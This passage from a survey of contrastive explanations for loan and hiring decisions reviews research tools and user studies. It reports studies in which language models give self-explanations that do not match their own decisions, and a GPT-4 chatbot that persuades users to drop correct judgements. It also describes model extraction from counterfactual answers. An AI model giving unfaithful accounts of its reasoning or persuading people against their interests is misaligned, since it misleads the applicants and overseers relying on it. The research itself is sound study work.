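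Wang and colleagues had 41 crowdworkers use GAM Coach in a made-up lending scenario. Participants found it usable and useful, and preferred personalised plans to generic ones. Some also discovered patterns in the model that made no sense to them, which a fixed list of advice might never have revealed. But none had to carry out a plan, so the study cannot show whether people choose plans they can complete.

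When a user revises a condition, most methods discard their earlier work and search again from the original record. *UGCE* (Fragkathoulas and Pitoura, 2025) searches with a genetic algorithm, as LORE does, but keeps the altered records it has already generated. When the user adds a condition, UGCE repairs the records that violate that condition and continues searching from there.

Fragkathoulas and Pitoura tested this on five datasets with simulated changes to the conditions and no human participants. Continuing the search was faster than starting again, but it found an answer for fewer people:

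| Dataset | Time, starting again | Time, continuing | People with an answer, starting again | People with an answer, continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 22 s | 18 s | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| HELOC (home loans) | 37 s | 31 s | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| COMPAS | 39 s | 29 s | 93.1% | 47.9% |
| Adult Income | 4.2 min | 2.7 min | 99.6% | 79.6% |
| Adult Income, California 2023 | 58 min | 22 min | 99.99% | 57.4% |

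The times are totals for everyone in the test with an unfavourable prediction, about 20,200 people in the Californian data, so continuing the search saved roughly a tenth of a second per person. That saving is too small to notice in a conversation, whereas many people would notice getting no answer. Fragkathoulas and Pitoura attribute the failures to searches that get stuck near their old solutions. A lender could avoid most of the loss by starting a new search whenever the continued one fails, and should do so before telling an applicant that she has no options.

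### When conversation makes wrong advice more convincing

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation helps people judge a model's output. The study analysed data from 306 participants, who acted as loan officers and assessed ten applications each. For each application, participants first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and they could change their decision.

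A control group saw only the advice. The other four groups could also consult the same five kinds of explanation, including feature scores, the smallest change that would reverse the advice, and the results of their own hypothetical changes. One group used a dashboard, and two used chatbots with fixed menus. One of these chatbots also commented on the participant's own reasons. The last group could type any question to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4, which chose the explanation and wrote the reply.

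| | Accuracy of final decisions | Kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong | Switched to the advice when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 57% | 35% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 50% |
| Menu chatbot | 67% | 23% | 60% |
| Menu chatbot with comments | 64% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 11% | 48% |

(The last two columns cover only cases in which the participant first disagreed with the advice.)

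Every kind of explanation made people more likely to give up a correct answer, and the GPT-4 chatbot did this significantly more than the dashboard. Only the plain menu chatbot made people significantly more likely to switch to correct advice. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

He and colleagues predicted that chatbots would improve understanding, but their tests did not support this. Participants with the GPT-4 chatbot were worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the features that mattered most to the system. They also took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for those with the dashboard. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which fluent answers make people feel they understand more than they do.

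The researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans for the study, so that result needs to be replicated. The participants were also judging other people's applications, whereas a refused applicant knows her own history and wants the loan, which may make her harder to persuade. Still, if a bank's chatbot can persuade a loan officer to abandon a correct judgement, it might also persuade an applicant to drop a justified complaint, which would benefit the bank.

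TalkToModel's results are consistent with these because the tasks differed. Its participants looked up facts about a model and found them faster through conversation. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had to decide whether to believe the model, and easier access to its reasons did not help them decide.

### When the language model made the decision

In these systems, a language model reads questions or writes answers about a prediction that another model made. Separate programs produce the explanation. The language model can make mistakes in the wording, but anyone can compare the wording with the program's output.

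A lender or employer might instead have a language model judge the applications and then ask it why it decided as it did. The model writes a contrastive example the same way it writes any other text, without a separate program searching for the nearest approved record. The example is true only if the model would decide differently when given the altered application.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, checked this for seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They built small datasets containing every possible combination of values for two to four features. One dataset combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education, 1,920 people in all, and each model predicted whether each person earned more than 50,000 dollars. This showed exactly where each model's prediction changed. They then asked each model to alter each record so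 that it would make the opposite prediction, and entered the altered record in a new conversation to see whether its prediction changed.

On the income data, 97% of the altered records changed the answer on average, but the alterations were usually much larger than necessary. When asked for a house worth over 1.5 million dollars, o3 often gave the largest one possible, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. That house would get the other answer, and a refused applicant would get the loan if she earned a million, but neither example shows where the answer changes.

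When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the answer, the share of changed records that did so fell to 36%. An applicant who followed such advice would usually be refused again.

Poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain the models' failures, since o3 was right every time when asked which of four houses was closest to a given one. The researchers also read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering, and found no attempt to predict its own decision. It treated the question as being about a different model. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

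These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Larger models may also do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten older open models to reverse their own verdicts on texts, such as film reviews, by making small edits. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked. But replacing "terrible" with "great" in a review is easier than finding the income at which a decision changes, and Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success.

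Kalyvas and colleagues also found that explanations can be made to look better without becoming more accurate. When they told the models to name the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important, but less likely to change the model's decision.

A related study, Rastogi's *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), tested reasons of the form "I rejected this option because it doesn't mention X". Small open models chose between possible answers to quiz questions, and each answer came with a short profile. About 32% of the models' specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the fact the model called missing. Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. When three of the models had four options, this changed their choice more often than adding an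 irrelevant sentence of the same length. Rastogi found no significant effect when the same models had six options, or when three other models had four. If hiring software gave reasons like these, a rejected candidate could supply the missing qualification and find that it made no difference.

Evidence on newer models is more favourable, though it concerns explanations in general. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made decisions about cases such as a patient's risk of heart disease and explained them. Five other models then predicted each model's decision about a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation. The explanations made these predictions 4 to 11 percentage points more accurate, but 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma,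 GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Training can also help. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of experiments in which they edited a request and recorded whether a model's behaviour changed. They then trained models to predict the outcomes. The models became much better at this, including on kinds of requests not covered in training, and roughly matched a stronger model that saw only the conversation.

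The two teams disagree about whether a model has information about itself that an outsider cannot learn. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that a model's explanations of its own decisions were more informative than other models' explanations of the same decisions, even when the other models were stronger. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on each other's behaviour and found that each could predict the other's behaviour as well as its own. Both findings could be right, because Karvonen and colleagues tested yes-or-no predictions after training, not written explanations.

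A lender does not have to settle this question before using such a model. It can enter the altered application in a new conversation, several times if the output varies, and see whether the decision changes. It could also use an ordinary search procedure to find the alterations, as it would with any other opaque model. An applicant can't do either without access to the model, and she can't tell from a confident, well-written explanation whether anybody has checked it.

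### What repeated questions give away

Every answer reveals something about the model, and sometimes a few answers reveal all of it. Suppose the lender in the loan example tells the man that any one of three changes would be enough: being 7.5 years older, earning 6,000 euros more or owing 3,000 euros less. Each change closes the same gap, so if he calls that gap 30 points, a year of age adds 4 points, 1,000 euros of income adds 5 and 1,000 euros of debt subtracts 10. His record comes to 5 × 40 − 10 × 10 + 4 × 35 = 240 points, so approval requires 270. He now has the lender's whole rule without having seen a score, and could decide anyone's application exactly as the lender would.

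This works because he knows the rule is a weighted sum. Working out a more complicated model takes many more questions. In *Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), Ulrich Aïvodji, Alexandre Bolot and Sébastien Gambs collected contrastive examples from opaque models and used them to train copies. The copies agreed closely with the originals even with relatively few questions. Contrastive examples are especially useful for this because they tend to lie just across the threshold, which is the hardest part of the model to locate by guessing.

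An obvious defence is to reveal less in each answer. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models from commercial prediction services, including Amazon's, and considered rounding the scores the services returned or leaving them out. They found that damaging attacks were still possible when a service returned only its decision. Rounding also hurts honest users. If the lender rounds the debt target of 7,000 euros down to 6,500, the man pays off 500 euros more than he needs to, and if it rounds up to 7,500, he is refused again.

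Limiting the number of questions does less harm. An applicant may need a few dozen, all about records similar to her own, while someone copying a complicated model needs many more, about many kinds of people. Lenders already verify applicants' identities, so they can set a limit per person. A competitor could still recruit many applicants and pool their answers. A limited right to query a model may also help people challenge decisions.

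Limiting the number of questions an applicant can ask does not solve the problem of gaming. If changing the stated purpose of the loan from "holiday" to "home repairs" is enough to get it approved, an applicant may find this out with her second question. The lender would do better to verify such entries or stop using them. Income and debts are safer to discuss because a bank can check them against payslips and credit files.

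The risk to other people's privacy depends on where the answers come from. In its tests, UGCE started from the records of real people in the training data who had received the other outcome, so an altered record could end up very close to a real person's. Someone who recognised a neighbour's unusual job and age might learn the neighbour's income. Methods that build records from scratch avoid this problem but can still leak information. Martin Pawelczyk, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Seth Neel showed that the distance between a record and its contrastive example can help an attacker guess whether that record was in the training data, partly because models often behave differently on the cases they trained on than on new ones. For a lender's model, a correct guess reveals that a particular person once borrowed money there. Letting applicants ask only about their own records would make this harder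 to exploit.

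## How can one tool combine background knowledge with dialogue?

A program can combine background knowledge with dialogue if it stores the model's rules and the user's knowledge in the same form. It can then add or remove a fact at any point in a conversation and work out a new answer. REASONX, short for "reason to explain", does this with linear constraints, which are equations and inequalities such as "age ≥ 35" or "debts = 0.4 × income". State, Ruggieri and Turini wrote its core in Prolog, a programming language for logical deduction, and describe it in *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming* (2023). Developers control the core from Python. Their 2026 paper adds a formal query language and an evaluation.

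### From a decision tree to constraints

REASONX needs a decision tree, which can be the lender's own model or a global or local surrogate for an opaque model. Each path through the tree becomes a list of constraints that must all hold. For example, a path that leads to a refusal might be "debts > 8,000 and income < 30,000". REASONX also stores a confidence for each leaf, which is the estimated probability that the prediction is correct or, if the tree is a surrogate, that it matches the opaque model's output.

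One constraint may involve several features. The lender's formula in the loan example combines income, debts and age in one inequality, so it counts as a tree with a single question. Categories have to become numbers first, so housing, with the values "rent", "own" and "mortgage", becomes three numbers that are each 0 or 1 and add up to 1. REASONX adds these constraints itself, so an altered record can never show someone as both renting and owning.

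The user's background knowledge takes the same form. If F is the person's actual record and CE is the altered one, a user could write:

| Knowledge | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Nobody can change their birthplace | CE.birthplace = F.birthplace |
| People only get older | CE.age ≥ F.age |
| The applicant needs at least 10,000 euros | CE.amount ≥ 10,000 |
| Each extra 1,000 euros of income repays 500 euros of debt | CE.debts = F.debts − 0.5 × (CE.income − F.income) |

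When the last constraint applies and his age is fixed, the man in the loan example needs only an income of at least 43,000 euros to be approved. The causal model gave the same answer, and it fails in the same way if he repays less than expected.

### The query language

A question to REASONX is a combination of seven operators. State and colleagues illustrate them with a decision tree that predicts class 0 when x1 + x2 is below 5 and class 1 otherwise. Suppose class 0 is a refusal and class 1 an approval. An applicant has x1 = 2 and x2 = 2, and x1 cannot change.

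| Operator | What it does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| inst | Lists the paths that lead to a chosen outcome with at least a chosen confidence | F.x1 + F.x2 < 5 for the person, CE.x1 + CE.x2 ≥ 5 for the altered record |
| {U} | Adds the user's constraints | F.x1 = 2, F.x2 = 2, CE.x1 = F.x1 |
| cross | Joins the lists in every possible combination | One list with all five constraints |
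| sat | Removes lists that contradict themselves | Nothing to remove |
| π (projection) | Keeps only the chosen records or features | CE.x1 = 2, CE.x2 ≥ 3 |
| inf | Requires the distance to be as small as possible | CE.x1 = 2, CE.x2 = 3, at a distance of 1 |
| relax | Keeps a tiny margin from limits that a record may approach but not reach | Makes no difference here |

The projection gives the contrastive rule that the model would approve anyone with an x1 of 2 and an x2 of at least 3. The minimisation gives the nearest contrastive example, (2, 3).

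In a larger tree, cross pairs each path to a refusal with each path to an approval, and sat removes the pairs whose constraints cannot all be met. With three refusal paths and five approval paths, there are 15 combinations. A person's actual values fit only one of the refusal paths, so at most five combinations remain, and the user's constraints may remove more. If none remain, no record that the tree approves can meet the user's conditions.

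REASONX minimises the distance separately for each remaining combination, so the user gets the nearest example in each approved region, not just the nearest overall. On a small artificial dataset, State and colleagues asked for approved records in which two features were equal, and got one at a distance of 0.18 and another at 0.89. A person might still prefer the second, because distance is a poor measure of effort.

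Each operator takes and returns lists of constraints. This makes a dialogue possible, because a user can reuse part of an answer in the next question, or withdraw one condition and keep the rest.

### Questions about a group

Most explanation methods need a complete record, but REASONX also accepts a partial one. For example, a user can give x1 = 2 and leave x2 open. Everyone the tree refuses with this x1 has an x2 below 3. The contrastive rule is still "x1 = 2 and x2 ≥ 3", so it holds for all of them. Similarly, a lender could look for one rule for all refused applicants under 25.

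The query for the nearest example now has no answer, because there is no smallest distance. The refused person's x2 can be any number below 3, while the altered record's must be at least 3, so the gap between them can be arbitrarily small but never zero. The relax operator fixes this by keeping the refused person's x2 at or below 3 − ε, where ε (epsilon) is a tiny margin. The nearest pair is then a person with an x2 of 3 − ε and an example with an x2 of 3. If ε is 0.01, these are 2.99 and 3. State and colleagues print the two values the other way round, but the tree would refuse their example because its features add up to slightly less than 5.

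This nearest pair describes the refused person who came closest to approval. It would mislead someone with an x2 of 0, who needs three more units, not 0.01. The rule is more useful than the example for advising a group.

### An applicant investigates her age

The invented dialogue about age bias needs both background knowledge and the ability to withdraw it. REASONX first takes the reasons for the refusal from the applicant's path through the decision tree: her income is below 60,000 euros and she has not paid off her car lease. She then asks for two ways to get at least 10,000 euros with as little change as possible. This request adds an altered version of her record, a minimum loan amount and the goal of minimising the change. The two answers are that she would get the loan if she paid off the lease or if she were 45.

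To investigate the second answer, she replaces "age = 35" in her own record with "age ≤ 35" and keeps everything else. REASONX finds no path to an approval that fits these conditions. She finally asks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision for this group, and the answer is an age above 35. (The first answer gave 45 as the age she would need, so the invented figures do not quite agree.)

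The lender could have tested a few younger applicants one at a time, but might have missed an age at which the model approves. The constraint check covers every age up to 35 at once. But if the tree is only a surrogate, the result applies to the surrogate, and the lender would still have to run the same ages through the real model.

REASONX cannot process ordinary language, so State and colleagues wrote the dialogue by translating the kind of answers it can compute. They also show a real session, which uses the Adult Income data and treats a predicted income above 50,000 dollars as an approved loan. The decision tree approves people with a capital gain (a profit from selling assets) between 5,119 and 5,316.50 dollars, or above 7,055.50 dollars if they are also over 20. The person in the session is 19, and fixing their age with "F.age = 19" rules out the second option. The user then replaces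 that constraint with "F.age <= 19" and learns that a gain just above 5,119 dollars is also the nearest change for anyone younger.

Unlike a single example, the rules in this session show that someone who was told to aim for a gain of 5,119 dollars might lose the approval by gaining 6,000, because neither rule covers that amount.

In the 2026 paper, State and colleagues repeat the applicant's test on 1,000 people from the same data, allowing only age, race or sex to change, alone or in pairs. In the first row below, the model is itself a tree. The other two rows are for surrogates of one XGBoost model.

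| Share of people whose prediction could change | Age only | Sex only | Race only | Age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, five questions deep | 9.5% | 12.0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| XGBoost surrogate, three questions deep | 5.1% | 6.9% | 0% | 13.2% |
| XGBoost surrogate, five questions deep | 4.2% | 4.8% | 0% | 10.1% |

State and colleagues treat such cases as initial evidence of discrimination that needs further investigation. The test doesn't cover features that stand in for a protected one. The results for XGBoost are also less certain than those for the tree. Its two surrogates give different shares even though they imitate the same model, and a model may use race even if a small surrogate does not. An auditor with access to XGBoost could avoid this uncertainty by changing the sex or race in each record and running the model again.

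### Advice that holds under two models

When lenders retrain their models, advice based on the old model may fail. REASONX can search for advice that satisfies both versions, because a query may contain paths from more than one tree. Suppose a second tree refuses anyone whose x1 + x2 is below 6. For a person at (2, 2) whose x1 is fixed, the old tree requires an x2 of at least 3, but the new tree would still refuse them at 3 because it requires at least 4. A query for approval by both trees returns "x2 ≥ 4".

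To simulate retraining, State and colleagues split the Adult Income data in half and trained a tree on each part. For the same 61-year-old, the nearest approved record had a capital gain of 5,095.51 dollars under the first tree and 5,119.01 under the second. The combined query returned the ranges that satisfied both trees: 5,119 to 5,316.50 dollars, and above 7,073.50 dollars. A person who reached exactly the first tree's figure would have fallen 23.50 dollars short of the second's.

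This works only when both models exist. A lender that has just retrained its model could use it to find customers whose advice is no longer valid, but could not use it to tell an applicant what next year's model will require. State and colleagues therefore claim no guarantee against unspecified future changes.

The same kind of query can compare two models that are in use at the same time. For one person with a high predicted income, the rule from a small decision tree used capital gain and age, while the rule from a surrogate of XGBoost used capital gain and education. In another invented dialogue, a developer asks what would get an applicant approved by two credit models at once. Both would approve a loan of between 8,000 and 10,000 euros if there were no lease on the car, so an applicant who needed at least 10,000 euros could borrow only exactly that amount.

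### How it compares with DiCE

State and colleagues compared REASONX with DiCE, which generates several contrastive examples per person, on 100 people from the Adult Income data. They used the tools to explain an XGBoost model. REASONX used a surrogate tree, whose fidelity was 0.921 at a depth of three questions and 0.948 at a depth of five.

| | People with an answer | Distance to the nearest example | Distance with race and sex fixed |
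|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE, five examples each | 100% | 0.821 | 0.532 |
| REASONX, depth 3 | 96% | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| REASONX, depth 5 | 96% | 0.047 | 0.047 |

Distance here is the L1 distance, the sum of the changes in all features. A numerical change counts as a share of that feature's range, and a change of category counts as 1. A change can be hard to make even when its distance is small. Capital gains in the data go up to about $100,000, so a gain of $5,096 for someone who had none counts as only 0.051.

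The last column suggests that DiCE was not finding the nearest records. Its average distance fell by a third when race and sex were fixed, but extra constraints can never bring the nearest permitted record closer. DiCE had probably been changing race and sex unnecessarily, and each change added 1 to the distance.

The table does not show that REASONX gives better advice, because its examples only have to satisfy the surrogate. The nearest example lies right at the surrogate's threshold, where a small difference between the surrogate and XGBoost is enough to turn an approval into a refusal. REASONX can check the example against the real model, but the comparison does not include how many examples passed. REASONX gives no answer in the missing 4% of cases because the surrogate tree and the model predict different outcomes for the person's actual data.

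DiCE's perfect answer rate may not be typical either. Fragkathoulas and Pitoura ran DiCE repeatedly on the same data with a different model and different constraints, and its success rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points.

REASONX starts over when the user revises a query, while UGCE continues its earlier search. This hardly matters with a small tree, since an unconstrained query at depth 5 took 0.29 seconds on average. But the time rises steeply with depth because the number of leaves can double with each extra level.

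### How it compares with Anchors

Anchors gives conditions that are sufficient for the actual outcome, so State and colleagues compared it with the rules that REASONX reads from a person's path. A rule's coverage is the share of all people it applies to, and its precision is the share of those people who get the same output. The user sets a minimum precision.

| | People with an answer | Conditions per rule | Precision | Coverage |
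|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors, minimum 0.80 | 100% | 1.6 | 0.887 | 0.234 |
| Anchors, minimum 0.95 | 100% | 2.7 | 0.930 | 0.174 |
| REASONX, depth 5, minimum 0.80 | 92% | 4.2 | 0.967 | 0.511 |
| REASONX, depth 5, minimum 0.95 | 76% | 4.0 | 0.988 | 0.602 |

The REASONX rules were more precise and more general than those from Anchors, but these averages leave out everyone who got no rule. When the minimum precision rose to 0.95, almost a quarter of people got no rule, and at depth 3 the share was 30%. These people fall in the leaves where the surrogate is least certain, so the averages cover easier cases. Anchors produced a rule for everyone, but at the higher setting its average precision was below the minimum.

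The longer rules may also contain conditions that make no difference. Suppose a tree first splits applicants by whether they are over 30, then refuses anyone with debts above 8,000 euros, whatever their age. The rule for a refused 40-year-old would include "age > 30", although age had no effect on the refusal. An anonymous reviewer for the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence raised this objection to an earlier version of the paper. State and colleagues reply that there may be several equally short versions of a rule, that finding them can take too much computation, and that a shortened rule may no longer be the shortest once the user adds a constraint. These are good reasons to keep the full path inside the program, but an applicant looking for age bias would still need to know whether the age condition mattered.

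### Results on credit data

REASONX did worse on some of the credit datasets than on Adult Income, which covers earnings rather than loans. With a global surrogate of depth 3 for an XGBoost model, it found a contrastive rule for 99% of people in the large Give Me Some Credit dataset, but only 77% in South German Credit, where the surrogate's fidelity was 0.767.

A local surrogate imitated the model much better on the German data, with a fidelity of 0.952, yet only 65% of people got a contrastive rule. State and colleagues attribute such results to the artificial records used for training. If all of these records receive the same outcome, the tree has no path to the other outcome. Their procedure varies only continuous features, so it treats 17 of the 20 features in the German data as unchangeable, even if the user would not.

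### How new is the combination?

Of the 17 methods that State and colleagues compare, eleven accept some kind of constraint and three are interactive. The interactive ones are REASONX, UGCE and *LIMEtree* (2020), which uses a surrogate tree and lets people customise the explanation. All three also accept constraints, so they all combine background knowledge with interaction. The comparison therefore supports a narrower claim than State and colleagues make when they describe REASONX as unique in combining its capabilities.

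The comparison also leaves out relevant tools, including GAM Coach by Wang and colleagues. *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (2024) presents a method in which users choose which features may change and within what range.

According to the comparison, only REASONX accepts partial descriptions of a person and reasons about several models at once. It also returns both rules and examples, and it produces all of these answers with the same few operators. The journal's reviewer called the work original "but limited". That seems fair for the combination of constraints with interaction, but support for questions such as "does anyone aged 35 or under qualify?" is a real addition.

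### Remaining limits

When the tree is a surrogate, every answer depends on its fidelity to the real model. REASONX can estimate the fidelity of a contrastive rule by drawing 10,000 random records that satisfy the rule and running them through the real model. For one rule about the XGBoost model, 99.8% of the records received the predicted outcome. But the sampling treats all combinations as equally likely, even ones that rarely occur, and it works only if the rule fixes every category and limits every continuous feature. For models made of trees, a developer could avoid surrogates altogether by using *PyXAI*, a program from the French research laboratory CRIL. It explains random forests and boosted trees directly and guarantees that its explanations match the model's behaviour.

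REASONX accepts only linear constraints. A user can require debts to stay below 40% of income, but cannot limit the yearly interest if both the loan amount and the interest rate may change, because the interest is one multiplied by the other. When REASONX looks for the closest alternative and some features are categories, it returns only one choice of categories for each path, even if others are equally close, so the user may miss an option that would suit her better. The tool also handles only tabular data, so it could not explain a decision based on the text of a CV.

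An applicant could not use REASONX without help, because its interface is for developers who write Python. State and colleagues propose adding a language model to translate between ordinary language and queries. This would bring back the risk seen with TalkToModel, which sometimes answered a different question from the one the user had asked.

The papers use only constructed cases, and none of them tests REASONX with users. The study with legal scholars in State's doctoral thesis, *Explainability requirements and a declarative explanation tool* (2024), did not test how well people work with REASONX either. The evaluation measures distances, rule lengths and answer rates, so it does not show whether an applicant who could question the model this way would understand the decision better.

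## Do contrastive explanations help the people who receive them?

REASONX is one of many contrastive methods that lack user tests. In 2021, Mark Keane and colleagues reviewed 117 papers on contrastive explanations and found that 21% included tests with people. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, add that only about 7% tested specific properties of the proposed method. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, cite a later paper for the claim that 7% included any user test, so the exact share with user tests is uncertain.

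Researchers have run more experiments since then, but they have also kept inventing methods. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, put the number of algorithms at over 350. Most of the newer experiments compare types of explanation, so they do little to help a bank choose among those algorithms.

The experiments also measure different things: whether people are satisfied with an explanation, whether they can predict what the model will do in other cases, and whether they get a better decision by acting on the explanation. A loan applicant needs the last of these, but it is the hardest to test.

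### Satisfaction and prediction

Warren and colleagues gave 127 people a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving, based on five features such as weight and units drunk. Participants predicted the app's answer for 40 drinkers and saw the correct answer after each. One group also saw a contrastive explanation (the drinker would have been under the limit with three units instead of five), and another saw a causal one (the drinker is over the limit because he drank five units). All participants then judged 40 more drinkers without feedback.

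| | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Guessing would get about 50% of answers right. The contrastive group got roughly four more answers right out of 80 than the group without explanations, a significant difference. The paper gives the effect size as 0.22 standard deviations, but its means and standard deviations imply almost 0.6. The contrastive and causal groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, yet the contrastive group was much more satisfied (by 0.76 standard deviations) and more trusting (by 0.88). A developer who relied on these ratings would have greatly overestimated how much better people predict with contrastive explanations than with causal ones.

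With practice, participants in all groups got better at answering questions about categories, such as whether the drinker had eaten, but not questions about numbers, such as weight. This is discouraging for lending because income, debts and loan amounts are all numbers.

In other studies too, people's satisfaction with explanations didn't match their ability to predict the system. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment with an app that recommends insulin doses. Contrastive rules made people feel that they understood the app better, but people were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow it even when it was wrong. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites the opposite result from Wang and Yin, whose participants made better predictions without reliably becoming more confident in the model.

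People can even be satisfied with an explanation that has nothing to do with the decision. For *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima recruited 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants imagined applying for one, submitted real details about their work, education and housing, and later received a refusal. The refusal came with five altered profiles that would supposedly have led to an approval. Participants rated how reasonable each profile was as an explanation and whether they would act on it.

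The size of the changes had no effect on how reasonable participants found an explanation. Some distrusted small changes. One, who would have needed a university degree instead of a junior college one, asked "That's it?" Another gave the highest possible rating to a profile with ten changes, including a rise from employee to company president. But the explanations never mentioned income, even though the imaginary lender refused everyone because they had asked to borrow a third of their yearly income and its limit was a quarter.

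Participants were most willing to act on the smallest changes. Their willingness fell as the changes grew, then levelled off. This gives some support to methods that minimise distance, but only when the changes are small.

The measures researchers use to rank methods also poorly predict which explanations people like. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, 167 people rated 85 contrastive explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Their ratings correlated only weakly with seven computed measures, including the number of features changed and the distance from the original record. Combining several measures did not reliably help. With at most 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so moderate ones may exist. People can also like an explanation without learning from it, so a measure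 that doesn't match their ratings could still track something useful.

### Single examples and ranges

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared contrastive examples with contrastive rules in an experiment where 252 Americans played refused loan applicants. Some saw a single approved application, such as one with an income of 854 dollars. Others saw ranges within which the model would approve every application, such as an income of 412 to 1,013 dollars.

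Participants answered 12 questions about which changes would lead to an approval, whether a new application would succeed, and which small change could turn an approval back into a refusal. Those shown ranges got 9.2 right on average, compared with 5.5 for those shown single examples. This is a very large effect (partial eta squared was 0.47, and researchers usually call 0.14 large). The format of the explanation (table, sentence or chart) did not significantly affect understanding.

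Many people who were given a single example assumed that the model would also approve any application close to it. For the man in the loan example, debts of 7,000 euros are low enough but debts of 7,100 are not, and he cannot tell from a single example where the limit is. He could tell from a range. Ranges also made the test easier, because people who had one could often read the answer straight from it. The study had no group without an explanation, so it does not show whether single examples were better than nothing.

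Röber and colleagues included a group without explanations when they asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI system. The other groups received feature scores, single contrastive examples or ranges. While participants could see the system's prediction and any explanation, only those with ranges made significantly better estimates than the group without explanations. The estimated benefit of single examples was three-quarters as large but not significant (p = 0.08), and the types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another.

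Participants then had to predict the system's output for new houses without an explanation, and no group did significantly better than the group that had never seen one. In the last part, they could make their own estimate or leave it to the system. Participants shown ranges left it to the system more often than the group without explanations, but only when they had full information about the house.

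Röber and colleagues interpret the better price estimates as better understanding of the model, but participants could also have got closer to the true price by copying the system's prediction, which was usually more accurate than their own. Ranges seem to help people use the explanation in front of them, but the evidence that they help people learn how the model works is weak. Warren and colleagues' participants did learn a little, but they saw 40 explained cases, while a refused applicant usually sees only one.

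### Acting on the advice

Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether people could use an explanation to make a successful plan. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been turned down for internships. Each student was rated from zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters. They earned a bonus if the student's next application succeeded, and the bonus was larger for faster plans.

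For some students, participants saw a contrastive example with the ratings that would have been enough. For others, they saw the three most important skills listed in order, much like the reasons in an American refusal letter. The timetable also varied. The courses that the example implied sometimes fitted into two semesters and sometimes took three even though a two-semester plan existed. The timetable represented everything in a person's life that the model has no data on.

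| | Contrastive example | List of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| New applications accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Average semesters, suitable timetable | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Average semesters, unsuitable timetable | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred it | 74% | 26% |

The contrastive example did not make success significantly more likely, and it led to much slower plans when it did not suit the timetable (a large effect, r = 0.61). Most participants followed it closely anyway, while those with a list of reasons more often looked for a faster route. Yet three-quarters of the 100 participants preferred the contrastive example.

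In another experiment, giving people two contrastive examples led to more accepted applications than giving them the list of reasons, but the plans were still slower when the timetable was unsuitable. Adding the relative importance of each skill to the list did not significantly improve the results.

The task may have made the list of reasons seem more useful than it is. Every student needed at least three more stars and could take at most four courses, so participants could succeed without knowing exactly how much improvement was necessary. A loan applicant who reads "excessive debts" has no such limits to guide her. Participants also could not tell the program about the timetable and ask for another example, as they could with an interactive tool.

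None of the roughly 1,450 people in these six studies faced a real decision, and neither did the participants in the alien-feeding game or the experiments on dialogue. Tominaga and colleagues came closest by using people's own details, but their participants only said what they would do, rather than making changes such as paying off debts and then applying again.

### When the lender retrains its model

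Suppose the man in the loan example, who is 35 and earns 40,000 euros, reduces his debts from 10,000 to 7,000 euros, as the lender suggested. This brings his score up to the required 2.7. Meanwhile, the lender has retrained the model on newer data, and the weight on income has fallen from 0.05 to 0.048, which lowers his score by 0.08 points.

| Debts | Score under the old model | Score under the new model |
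|---|---|---|
| 10,000 euros | 2.40 | 2.32 |
| 7,000 euros | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| 6,000 euros | 2.80 | 2.72 |

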